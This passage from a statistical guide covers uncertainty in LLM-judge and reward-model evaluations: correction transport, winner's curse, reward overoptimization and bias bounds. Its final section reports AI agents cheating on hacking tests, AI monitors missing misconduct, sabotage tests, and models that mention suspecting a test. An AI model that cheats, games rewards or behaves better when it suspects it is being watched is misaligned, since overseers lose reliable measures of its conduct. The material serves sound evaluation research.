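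Sharing the correction didn't save labels here either. The PPI++ estimates in the table used the same total number of labels as the shared correction, with half going to each model.

### When the diagnostics look fine

The maths comparison is more worrying because the checks revealed no clear problem. The models were practically tied, $J$ was between 0.40 and 0.67, and the intervals for the difference in $J$ included zero for both judges. Shared correction still put Gemma 3 significantly behind, by more than the raw verdicts did. For Mistral Large, Fiedler calculates that the mismatch in error rates lowered Gemma 3's estimate by about 0.054, which is most of the estimate's total error of 0.073.

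The difference in $J$ is also an incomplete check. It is the sum of the differences in sensitivity and specificity, whereas $\delta$ weights these differences and subtracts one from the other. If a judge is more lenient towards one policy, its sensitivity for that policy is higher and its specificity lower. The two differences can then cancel in $J$ but increase the size of the bias.

On Fiedler's engineering questions, Mistral Large's sensitivity was 0.055 higher for Gemma 3 than for Qwen, and its specificity was 0.159 lower. The interval for the difference in $J$ (−0.104) included zero, yet shared correction estimated a gap of +0.208 between the two policies when the true gap was +0.012. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, or calculate $\delta$ itself with an interval.

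Raw verdicts can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large overestimated both models' accuracy by about 0.39. These errors cancelled, so the raw gap of 0.025 almost matched the true gap of 0.026. Shared correction increased the estimated gap to 0.126.

### Separate error rates for different kinds of response

If a judge's accuracy depends on response length, an evaluator could measure its error rates separately for short and long responses, as Lee and colleagues suggest. The correction then works for another policy if the judge's error rates are the same for equally good responses of the same length, whichever policy wrote them.

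Learning a correction on some agents and using it for a new one takes a lot of labels. Ameur and colleagues divided agents' runs into 48 groups by length, type of task and use of tools, and required at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures in each group. With 600 labels, the groups that met this requirement covered only 21% of a new agent's runs on average. With 4,800 labels they covered 80%, but the typical error in the estimated success rate was still 0.077. Labelling a random 12% of each agent's own runs reduced the error to about 0.02.

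They also tested a single shared correction on four partly simulated agents. They used the judge's exact error rates on the calibration data, which eliminated sampling error in those rates. The worst estimate was still off by 0.245 on average, and the method never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. Labelling a random sample of each agent's runs kept the bias of every agent's estimate below 0.003.

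When a new policy produces responses unlike any that have been labeled, the evaluator can report a range. In one of Ameur and colleagues' examples, the labels didn't cover 20% of an agent's runs. The success rate had to be between 0.445, if all of those runs failed, and 0.645, if they all succeeded. The true rate was 0.525, while extrapolating from short runs gave 0.431, which is below the range.

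### Auditing a correction before reusing it

Landesberg and Narayan propose testing directly whether a correction learned on one policy transports to another. The evaluator obtains 50 to 200 trusted labels for a random sample of the new policy's responses and calculates the mean residual. If the mean differs significantly from zero in a t-test, the evaluator either learns a new correction or does not report the new policy's absolute value.

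In one Chatbot Arena experiment, the correction was learned on the standard Llama policy and then audited on four others. It passed for the copy with a different random seed, the version with a modified prompt and the larger model. It failed for the deliberately unhelpful policy, whose corrected scores were too high by an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The unhelpful policy still ranked last, with a reported corrected value of about 0.48, compared with roughly 0.75 for the others. The 0.48 is probably from before the 0.31 was subtracted, because otherwise the original estimate would have been 0.79, ranking the policy first.

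A second experiment used programming problems, with unit tests as the ground truth and GPT-4o mini as the judge. The correction, learned on GPT-4o's answers, overrated GPT-4o mini's own code by 0.065 and a deliberately buggy policy by 0.28. Nearly a third of the buggy policy's scores fell in a low range where the correction had little training data.

### What passing an audit shows

An audit finds a shift of 0.31 easily, but the gaps between competing models are usually far smaller. If the residuals have standard deviation $s$ and the evaluator labels $m$ responses, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about

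$$\frac{2.8\,s}{\sqrt m}$$

The table uses $s = 0.30$, as in the earlier example of the augmented estimate.

| Labels | Shift detected 80% of the time | Chance of missing a shift of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.12 | 89% |
| 100 | 0.08 | 83% |
| 200 | 0.06 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 11% |

About ten labels would be enough to catch the unhelpful policy, whereas detecting a shift of 0.02 would take nearly 1,800. Landesberg and Narayan also use a stricter threshold for flagging a correction when they audit several policies, to avoid false alarms, but this makes it easier for a bad correction to pass. With four policies and 200 labels each, a policy with a shift of 0.03 would pass 86% of the time.

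An audit therefore can't show that the shift is zero. If 200 labels give a mean residual of exactly zero, the 95% interval is still ±0.04. An evaluator who can tolerate a shift of 0.02 should require the whole interval to lie within ±0.02, which takes about 860 labels even when the mean residual is zero. Landesberg and Narayan also warn that a zero average can hide opposite errors in different groups of responses. Those errors matter if the evaluator later reports results by group or changes the mix of prompts.

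Treating a passed audit as proof that the correction applies to the new policy again produces intervals that are too narrow. Suppose the true shift is 0.03 and the reused correction gives a standard error of 0.01. With 200 separate audit labels, the policy passes 71% of the time, and when it does, the reported 95% interval contains the true value only about 15% of the time.

Using the audit labels for an augmented estimate is better, whether or not the test is significant, because that estimate does not require the old correction to hold for the new policy. Reusing the old correction saves labels only if the evaluator has another reason to believe the shift is small, such as a long record of audits on similar policies.

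When both policies have labels, the judge may add little precision. Li found that adding the judges' verdicts to 80 labelled tasks per comparison narrowed the interval by only 5%.

Evaluators who check the results after each new label and stop once the answer looks clear need a *confidence sequence*, an interval designed to stay valid at every check. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 runs each and recalculated the intervals after every run. The ordinary 95% interval contained the true value at every check in only 54% of the audits. The confidence sequence was wider but did so in 99.5%. Its guarantee holds only if the policy stays the same throughout the audit, so each new version of the policy needs a new confidence sequence.

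## What changes when the policy was optimised against the reward model?

Suppose a language model writes 16 answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. This is *best-of-N sampling* with N = 16, the simplest way to optimise a policy against a reward model because it doesn't require retraining the language model. An answer may win because it is good or because the reward model overrated it, and often for both reasons. The reward model therefore overrates the winning answers on average, even if its errors average zero over all 16. This is called the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

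The bias is easy to calculate when the true rewards and the reward model's errors are normally distributed. Let the true rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the errors be independent of them, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. A reward model with errors of this size is fairly good, and would pick the better of two random answers 85% of the time. Its scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2} = 1.118$. The largest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages $1.766 \times 1.118 = 1.97$.

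Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of a high score is real. With means of zero, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \hat r] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\mathrm{Var}(r) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}\;\hat r = \frac{1}{1.25}\,\hat r = 0.8\,\hat r$$

The winning answers therefore have an average true value of $0.8 \times 1.97 = 1.58$, so the plug-in estimate of 1.97 is 0.39 too high. With 400 prompts, the usual 95% interval is 1.97 ± 0.06, and the estimate is about 13 standard errors above the true value. Widening the interval symmetrically is a poor remedy because half of the extra width covers values above 1.97, where the true value is least likely to be.

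| N | Average winning score | True value | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.15 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 256 | 3.16 | 2.53 | 0.63 |

The overestimate grows without limit, but slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that the expected maximum of N standard normal draws is at most $\sqrt{2\log N}$.

Choosing among whole policies has the same effect. Suppose a developer scores 20 equally good versions of a model and reports the one with the highest score. If the errors are independent and each score has a 95% interval of the right width, the reported version's interval contains its true value only about 60% of the time.

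### Heavy tails and errors related to quality

If the reward errors are correlated with quality, the bias can grow or vanish. With a correlation of +0.5, the reward model exaggerates the differences between good and bad answers. The winning score then averages 2.34 and the true value 1.67. The selected answers are better than with uncorrelated errors, but the overestimate is larger. With a correlation of −0.5, the reward model compresses the differences, and the winning score and the true value both average 1.53.

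This second case arises when the reward equals the best possible prediction of the true reward, given the preference data and a correct prior. Its average is then right for any policy chosen with the same data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this fact in a proof. A real reward model may come close to this prediction on responses like those in its training data, but optimisation tends to move a policy away from such responses.

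Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out what happens with other kinds of error. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward of responses whose score is at quantile $u$ for their prompt, so that $Q(0.99)$ describes responses that outscore 99% of the others. The value of best-of-N is then

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

The weight $N u^{N-1}$ shifts towards the highest scores as N grows. With N = 64, about half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores, a range that hardly affects a reward model's average accuracy. The result for large N depends on how quickly large errors become rare, as the table shows for bounded true rewards.

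| Reward error | True value as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rises towards the best possible reward |
| Laplace, with somewhat heavier tails | Rises, then levels off |
| Heavy-tailed, such as Student's t | Returns to the average of unselected responses |
| Normal, but most variable for bad responses | Can end below that average |

With normal errors, an error of 5 is so much rarer than an error of 4 that an extreme score probably belongs to a response that is also good. With heavy-tailed errors, the two are almost equally rare, so an extreme score is little evidence of quality. If bad responses have the most variable errors, they get most of the extreme scores. In one simulation with such errors, the true value fell as N grew, even though the scores ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

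Developers usually penalise a policy in training for moving far from the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) finds that this penalty doesn't solve the problem when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

The effect of optimisation also depends on which responses the reward model overrates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates best-of-N exactly for a small set of possible outputs with an average true reward of 0.31. As N increased, the average true reward rose to 0.68 and then fell towards 0.10 when the reward model overrated rare, bad outputs, but it fell from the start when the model overrated a common bad output.

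### Experiments with a synthetic true reward

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this effect in 2022. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against each smaller model, by best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and used the gold model to score the results.

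The small model's score kept rising while the gold reward rose and then fell. The researchers measured optimisation by the *KL divergence*, which describes how far the policy's responses have moved from the original policy's. For best-of-N it is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 1.8 for N = 16. With $d$ as its square root, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

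where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the decline. A KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the small model's own score, so an evaluator can't use these curves to calculate how much to subtract from a reported score. They also warned that real reward models might behave differently, partly because the gold model and the small ones could share errors.

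Later work has confirmed much of this. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports similar degradation in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less.

The original study found no clean rule for how results depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues addressed this using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward that best-of-N reached grew linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data added slightly less than the last. For the smallest reward model, though, $\log M$ fitted almost as well.

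The decline in true value now looks less universal. The survey cites a proof that a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for a broad class of best-of-N methods. But Gui and colleagues checked 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, using answers with known correctness, and found few declines, all in code generation. They used only 32 responses per prompt, so the true value could still decline at larger N. Even if it never falls, it can be well below the reward model's score.

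In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) repeated the gold-model design with AI judges and creative writing. On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered at once. But the judges that answered at once trained better policies in seven of eight comparisons. When a policy was trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, its rating from the gold judge rose to 803 and then fell to 501. The gold judge was a learned model that agreed with 79% of preferences inferred from Reddit votes, and a limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The ranking of the two kinds of judge may therefore depend partly on which model did the final scoring.

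### Training a new policy on the frozen reward

A reward model can seem accurate because the policy trained alongside it never produced the responses that the model misjudges. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tests for this by *relearning*, which means freezing the finished reward model, training a new policy on it from scratch, and measuring the new policy's true reward.

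McKinney and colleagues ran their main test on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They trained the reward model and a first policy together, using the policy's behaviour for the comparisons. With the same total number of comparisons, training the first policy for longer between rounds improved it, but new policies trained on the resulting reward did worse. They suspect that the better first policy produced mostly good runs, so the reward model's training data contained few examples of how to get from bad running to good.

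In a small grid world with two rooms, the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The first policy rarely visited the outer room, and some reward models gave high scores to squares there by accident. Many new policies went to those squares and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models lowered those mistaken scores, and every new policy then did at least as well as the first.

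These environments are very simple, and the effect of longer training didn't appear in the grid worlds. But relearning reveals errors that scoring the first policy can't reveal, provided the evaluator has a trusted way to judge the new policy.

### Scoring with a second reward model

The usual remedy is to score the final policy with a second reward model that was not used to optimise it. In the best-of-16 example, suppose the second model is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first model's. Its errors on the winning answers then average zero, so it gives the correct value of 1.58.

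If the two models' errors have correlation $\rho$, the second model overestimates the value by $\rho \times 0.39$. Afrin and Shihab's reward models had an average correlation of about 0.56. With that correlation, the second model's estimate would be 1.80, so more than half of the bias would remain.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) prove in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that training the second model on separate data doesn't make the evaluation safe when that model is biased. They study decisions such as which treatment to give a patient, where a model has to predict what would have happened under a different choice.

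In a version of their first example, a drug's benefit rises in a straight line from 0 at dose 0 to 1 at dose 0.99, then drops to 0 at dose 1. A researcher has unlimited data on random doses and fits a straight line through the origin. The line's typical error is only about 0.06, because it is badly wrong only for the highest doses. But it predicts the greatest benefit, 0.995, at dose 1, where the true benefit is 0. A second line fitted to separate data would be the same, so comparing the two would not reveal the error. A reward model that has learned "longer is better" could fail in the same way on a policy trained to write very long answers.

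The second example uses a model of the right form, but with a penalty on large coefficients. Suppose education helps refugees find work equally in cities A and B, but nearly all past refugees went to B. We can't tell from the data whether education helps everywhere or only in B, so the penalty splits the effect evenly between the two explanations. The model then predicts that people with little education will do better in A. If education raises the outcome by $b$ per standard deviation, a policy based on this model appears to gain about $0.2b$ more than it does. Models trained on separate samples make nearly the same split, so their predictions agree.

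The researchers also simulated the placement of refugees in 43 US locations, with outcomes designed so that no placement policy could beat random assignment. They trained each model on 33,000 simulated refugees and used it to place 1,000 more. Under a standard evaluation method, the estimated employment gains were around 60%, even though no real gain was possible. Evaluating with models trained on bootstrap samples removed most of the bias for one type of model and none for another. The researchers didn't simulate evaluation with models trained on fully separate samples, so the argument against that approach is based only on the two theoretical examples.

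The simulation doesn't show that real refugee-matching programmes fail, only that this form of evaluation can't be used to determine whether they work. Such evaluations are common. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from optimised decisions, 53 measured the gains with a model's predictions, and 35 used the same model that had chosen the decisions.

### Choosing a policy that a held-out test can confirm

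*Inverse propensity weighting* avoids predicted outcomes. The evaluator takes real outcomes $r_i$ from an earlier policy and weights them by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the earlier one's, $W_i$, as in the correction from logged preferences. The estimated gain is

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i\,(W_i - 1)$$

If the evaluator knows the earlier policy's probabilities and nobody used the test outcomes to choose the new policy, this estimate is unbiased, but it can be very noisy. For example, if the earlier policy chose among ten actions at random and the new policy always takes the predicted best action, 90% of the records get a weight of zero.

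*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) proposes a method that takes this test into account when choosing the policy. The method predicts each candidate's gain and its *z-score*, the gain divided by the standard error it would have in the test. It then finds the policies for which a higher gain is possible only with a lower z-score, and the developer picks one of them. The policy with the highest expected z-score stays close to the earlier one and changes its probabilities most where the predicted gain is large and outcomes vary little.

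The predictions may still be wrong, in which case the chosen policy may be no better than the old one. But the held-out test remains valid, so it usually won't confirm a gain that doesn't exist. The test needs true outcomes, however. If a reward model supplied $r_i$, the method would give an unbiased estimate of the gain in the reward model's score but wouldn't correct that model's errors.

### Evaluating best-of-N from logged responses

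For a language model behind a commercial interface, the evaluator often can't see the probability of a response, which these weights require. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, found that best-of-N doesn't need it. If no two responses tie, a response's weight depends only on $F_i$, the share of fresh responses to the same prompt that score lower:

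$$\hat V_N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[\hat r_N(x_i) + N F_i^{\,N-1}\,(r_i - \hat r_i)\Big]$$

Here $\hat r_N(x_i)$ is the predicted reward of the best-of-N answer, and $r_i - \hat r_i$ is the residual of one logged response with a trusted label. The weight $N u^{N-1}$ also appears in Gui and colleagues' formula. With N = 16, a logged response that beats 90% of fresh ones gets a weight of 3.3, while one that beats half of them gets a weight near zero.

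The researchers tested this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers, using three language models and two reward models. Each estimate used one labelled response for each of 3,973 prompts. The table gives the range over the six combinations for N = 256.

| Estimate | Typical error | Width of 95% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.01–0.10 | 0.001–0.007 | 0% |
| Weighting alone | 0.16–0.20 | 0.63–0.74 | 92–95% |
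| Weighting with a learned reward | 0.04–0.10 | 0.13–0.36 | 75–90% |

The plug-in estimate had the smallest typical error, but its interval was the least reliable and never contained the true accuracy when N was 4 or more. In one combination the estimate was too low, so the bias isn't always upward. Coverage was also zero with two learned rewards trained independently of the model that picked the winners, which is direct evidence against relying on a second model.

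The corrected method had close to 95% coverage for most values of N. It did worse at N = 256 because so few logged responses resembled the winning ones that the 3,973 labels were only about as informative as 25. This is another reason to prefer fresh labels on the final policy's own responses.

Schweisthal and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing N. It calculates a lower confidence bound on the gain for each candidate N, adjusted for the number of candidates, and picks the N with the highest bound. If no bound is above zero, it uses a single response. In large samples, the rule should choose a harmful N at most 5% of the time. In two of the GSM8K combinations, it did so in 12% and 14% of repetitions, so the guarantee is only approximate at this sample size.

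### Penalties on uncertain rewards

Developers can also discourage a policy from seeking out responses that the reward model is unsure about. A common version scores each response with an ensemble and uses

$$\hat r_{\text{penalised}} = \text{average score} - \gamma \times \text{variance of the scores}$$

where the developer chooses $\gamma$. This can lead to a better policy, but the penalised score isn't an estimate of the policy's value. In the best-of-16 example, every response has the same error variance of 0.25. If the penalty used exactly this variance, it would lower all scores equally and the same answers would win. The penalised average would match the true value only if $\gamma$ happened to be 1.58, and for best-of-256 it would have to be 2.53. If the ensemble's members share an error, the penalty also misses responses that they all overrate.

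Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, avoid the ensemble by using the reward model's last layer. They define a region of plausible last-layer weights and train the policy to do well under the worst weights in it, compared with a set of reference responses. The resulting penalty on the whole policy is

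$$b\,\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}$$

where $g$ is the difference in average features between the policy's responses and the reference responses, $M$ summarises the features in the preference data, and $b$ sets the size of the region. This has the same form as the standard error $\sqrt{d^\top\Sigma\,d}$ from two-step theory. In tests on assistant and summarisation data, human-assisted evaluation favoured the resulting policies.

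A penalty of this kind could give a valid lower bound. If the region contains the true weights, the bound holds for every policy at once, including the optimised one. A 95% interval for a single policy fixed in advance extends 1.96 standard errors each way, but a region that covers all policies needs 2.45 standard errors with two features, and about 65 with the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B's last layer. Developers who choose a smaller $b$ because it trains better policies lose the guarantee. Like the two-step standard error, the bound also does not account for systematic error in the reward.

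## What should a report of an alignment evaluation state about uncertainty?

Language models now grade many of the tests for sabotage, cheating and other misconduct by AI systems. Evaluators who published such tests in 2026 differed considerably in what they reported about grader errors and sampling.

### What evaluators reported in 2026

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports a test of whether models would sabotage safety research. Four models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company, and a language model graded their conduct. The grader flagged a small share of runs. People reviewed a subset of the flagged runs and judged every one a false alarm, mostly because the model had a reasonable justification for a poor choice. The finding of no sabotage therefore depends on human review, and reporting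 only the grader's raw rate would have been misleading.

Reviewing flagged runs reveals false alarms but not missed sabotage. The researchers had no confirmed cases of sabotage, so they found the grader hard to tune and couldn't measure how much it missed on real examples. They built the scenarios by combining four factors, such as the purpose of the research and whether the model worked alone, so the scenarios aren't a random sample of real work. Two of the models often refused to help, and a refused task gives little chance to observe sabotage, so there is less evidence than the number of runs suggests.

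The model that simulated the users could rewind a conversation and try again, so one run could have several branches. Souly and colleagues describe three ways to score a run: by its last branch, by whether the behaviour occurred on any branch, or by the average over branches. If a model misbehaves on one of four branches, but not the last, the three scores are 0, 1 and 0.25.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests of hacking ability in which models broke the rules, for example by searching the internet for the solution. An AI monitor read each run to look for cheating. The institute revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, used cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how much the monitor missed, and presented the resulting rates as lower bounds. This is more than many evaluators report. But the rates are lower bounds only if the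 remaining false alarms are fewer than the misses. The estimate of the misses may also be too low, because cheating that people find by hand is probably easier to detect than cheating that nobody found.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, reports in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that the company ran each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%. An agent would score 0.8% if it cheated in one of 125 runs, or if it never cheated and the grader wrongly flagged one run. Neither chance nor grading errors could plausibly explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, but either could change the order of two agents that both score around 1%.

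Anthropic uses a much larger test. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the method, describes 2,300 sessions per model, drawn from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. One model investigates and another scores the behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions. Based on this audit, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as "a slight regression" on overall misaligned behaviour compared with Opus 5.

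With so many scenarios, sampling error is small. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, the standard error is about 0.03 points even when the evaluator counts scenarios instead of sessions. A judge that was 0.1 points stricter about a new model's style would then make the model appear to have clearly regressed. Testing many dimensions also produces false positives. If two models behaved identically, tests at the 5% level on 30 dimensions would still find 1.5 differences on average.

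The definition of misconduct can affect a result more than sampling error does. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares audits of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs, and another audit had found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of successful runs, or about 15% of all runs. The audits covered different models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but error bars for sampling would not have covered the gap. The new audit also has only one run for each combination of 22 models, 23 tasks and three prompts, or 1,518 runs in total. A single model's cheating rate under one prompt therefore has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points. Telling a model not to cheat seemed to increase cheating in four cases, but some of these could be due to chance.

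### Why rare misconduct is hard to measure

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs. A judge catches 90% of the misconduct (its sensitivity, with misconduct now as the thing to detect) and clears 98% of the harmless runs (its specificity). The share of runs it flags is

$$0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.02 = 0.0288$$

or 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the flags are false alarms. An evaluator who knew both error rates exactly could recover the true 1% with the Rogan-Gladen correction. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate them. If the specificity comes from 200 harmless runs, its standard error is $\sqrt{0.98 \times 0.02/200} = 0.0099$, and the 95% margin that this alone adds to the corrected rate is

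$$1.96 \times \frac{1 - 0.01}{0.90 + 0.98 - 1} \times 0.0099 = 0.022$$

The interval stays at 1% ± 2.2 percentage points no matter how many runs the judge grades. Narrowing the margin to half a percentage point would take about 3,800 harmless runs.

This interval starts at −1.2%, but a rate can't be negative. The normal approximation treats the estimated specificity as having a symmetric distribution around 98%. But 200 harmless runs produce only about four false alarms, and a count that small has a lopsided distribution because it can't fall below zero. If the evaluator knows the flag rate and the sensitivity exactly, the nominal 95% interval lies entirely above the true rate in about 9% of repetitions, when the 200 runs contain at most one false alarm. In another 21%, the runs contain six or more false alarms and the corrected rate is negative.

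The worst case is a sample with no false alarms. The estimated specificity is then 100% and its estimated variance is zero, so the evaluator reports a misconduct rate of 3.2% with no uncertainty from the specificity estimate. The bootstrap doesn't help, because resampling 200 runs without a false alarm never produces one.

An exact binomial interval does not assume a bell curve. For four false alarms in 200 runs, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is 0.55% to 5.04%. Applying the correction to both ends and replacing negative values with zero gives a misconduct rate between 0 and 2.6%.

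Lee and colleagues use an approximation that also includes the other sources of error. It adds one success and one failure to the counts behind the sensitivity and the specificity, adds about two of each to the judged runs, and shifts the centre of the interval slightly. In the example, with 10,000 judged runs and a sensitivity estimated from 100 known cases of misconduct, the interval is 0 to 2.9%. If the 200 harmless runs had produced no false alarms, some uncertainty would still have remained, because the method would have used a specificity of 201/202, or 99.5%.

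Where people can read the runs, a better design is to have experts check every flag. Out of 10,000 runs, the judge flags 288, and experts confirm 90 of those flags. The experts then read a random 500 of the 9,712 unflagged runs. If they find no misconduct, the 95% upper bound on the misconduct rate among unflagged runs is about $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of runs sampled, or 0.6% here. The misconduct rate among all 10,000 runs is then between 0.9% and 1.5%. This design requires 788 expert readings. It is a version of the augmented estimate in which every flagged run gets a trusted label and each unflagged run has about a 5% chance of getting one.

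The same rule applies to reports of no misconduct. If experts read 300 independent runs and find no sabotage, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

### An uncertainty budget

The standard error should cover errors that would average out over repetitions of the evaluation. For systematic errors, the report should state a *bias bound*, a limit $b$ on how far they could shift the result.

| Source | Where it belongs | How to estimate it |
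|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Standard error | Spread across prompts, with related ones grouped |
| Response sampling | Standard error | Several runs per prompt |
| Preference or calibration data | Standard error for having too few; bias bound for errors they all share | Two-step formula, bootstrap or residuals |
| Training seeds | Standard error, if another training run could change the result claimed | Retraining |
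| Annotator population | Standard error for who happened to be hired; bias bound if they differ from the declared population | Spread among annotators; a second group of annotators |
| Transport | Bias bound, unless the policy has its own trusted labels | Audits of similar policies |
| Optimisation | Bias bound, unless experts label the final policy's responses | Fresh labels |

Evaluators should avoid counting the same error twice. For example, the spread of scores across prompts already includes the randomness of the responses, and a bootstrap that retrains the reward model with a new seed each time already includes the seed noise. Evaluators don't need to count variation across training seeds at all if the claim is about one finished model and a fixed judge whose errors they correct with labels.

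Test results may also fail to carry over to real use. In the sabotage tests of Souly and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned first, and a preview of Opus 4.5 did in 17.1%. Mentioning a test doesn't mean that a model acts on the suspicion. But if a model misbehaved only when it didn't suspect a test, and suspected one in 36% of runs, the measured rate would be 36% lower than its rate when it suspected no test. A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it, so these figures don't give an upper bound on the error.

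### When annotators disagree

Trusted labels come from people, and people disagree about them. Lee and colleagues assume that there is no disagreement or that a protocol has settled it. Landesberg and Narayan treat the choice of who supplies the labels as a governance question that statistics can't answer. Both are reasonable ways to limit a paper's scope, but an evaluator still has to choose whose labels to use.

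The choice of how to combine annotators' votes can reverse a ranking. Suppose 30% of annotators would call any given response from policy A harmful, while all annotators would call the same 20% of policy B's responses harmful and none would call the rest harmful. By majority vote, A's harm rate is 0% and B's is 20%. By average vote, A's rate is 30% and B's is still 20%. Adding annotators wouldn't settle which policy is better, because the two rules define different true rewards. An evaluator should choose a rule before seeing the results and report the results under both if the rankings differ.

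The evaluator makes a similar choice about whom to ask. Doctors may notice a dangerous error in medical advice that patients miss, while patients may be better judges of whether they can follow the advice. If both groups matter, the evaluator should report a value for each, because a single average hides the disagreement and depends on how many of each group the evaluator hired.

Once the population is fixed, sampling people from it adds ordinary sampling error. In the earlier example with 250 expert ratings, the standard error was 0.019. If five experts supplied those ratings, and the standard deviation of average strictness across experts is 0.05, the differences in strictness add a standard error of $0.05/\sqrt5 = 0.022$, which brings the total to about 0.03. Spreading the 250 ratings over 25 experts would reduce the total to 0.022. In a comparison of two policies, differences in strictness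 largely cancel if the same experts rate both.

### Adding a bias bound to the interval

If the total bias is at most $b$ in either direction, an interval that allows for it is

$$\text{estimate} \pm (b + 1.96 \times \text{standard error})$$

The estimate's error is the bias plus random noise. The noise is smaller than 1.96 standard errors in 95% of repetitions, and the bias never exceeds $b$, so the interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time. When $b$ is large, the interval is slightly wider than necessary, because it can then miss on only one side and a multiplier of 1.645 would be enough.

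Independent standard errors combine by adding their squares. Bias bounds simply add up, because nothing guarantees that the biases will offset each other.

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a model's average honesty rating is above 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the corrected estimate is 0.84. The correction comes from last month's version of the model. Nobody used the judge to train or select either version, so optimisation adds no uncertainty.

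| Source | Standard error | Bias bound |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses | 0.005 | |
| Calibration labels | 0.010 | |
| Which annotators were hired | 0.006 | |
| Transport from last month's version | | 0.02 |
| Annotators unlike the declared population | | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.013 | 0.03 |

The usual error bar gives 0.84 ± 0.01, and the full standard error gives 0.84 ± 0.025, which still supports the claim. With the bias bound, the interval is 0.84 ± 0.055, or about 0.785 to 0.895, and the claim no longer follows.

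One objection is that the bound $b$ is a guess. A developer can choose a small value to support a claim of improvement, or one so large that a bad result looks inconclusive. Reports that use different bounds are also hard to compare. An interval that combines a measured standard error with a guessed bound can look more scientific than it is.

But leaving $b$ out sets it to zero, which is also a guess and usually a worse one. In Fiedler's biology comparison, an interval that did not allow for bias showed the better model far behind. The objection is a good reason to report $b$ separately from the standard error and to choose its value before seeing the results, but not to omit it.

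Evaluators can also avoid much of the argument by reporting the bias at which their conclusion would change. In the example, this is $0.84 - 0.80 - 0.025 = 0.015$. Readers who think last month's correction could be off by more than 0.015 should reject the claim, and they can decide this without accepting the developer's value of $b$.

Some bounds are based on evidence. If ten audits of similar versions found shifts of up to 0.02, then 0.02 is a reasonable starting bound, though each audit has sampling error and the next version may be less similar. For a bound on differences between annotators, a second group can rate a sample of the same responses.

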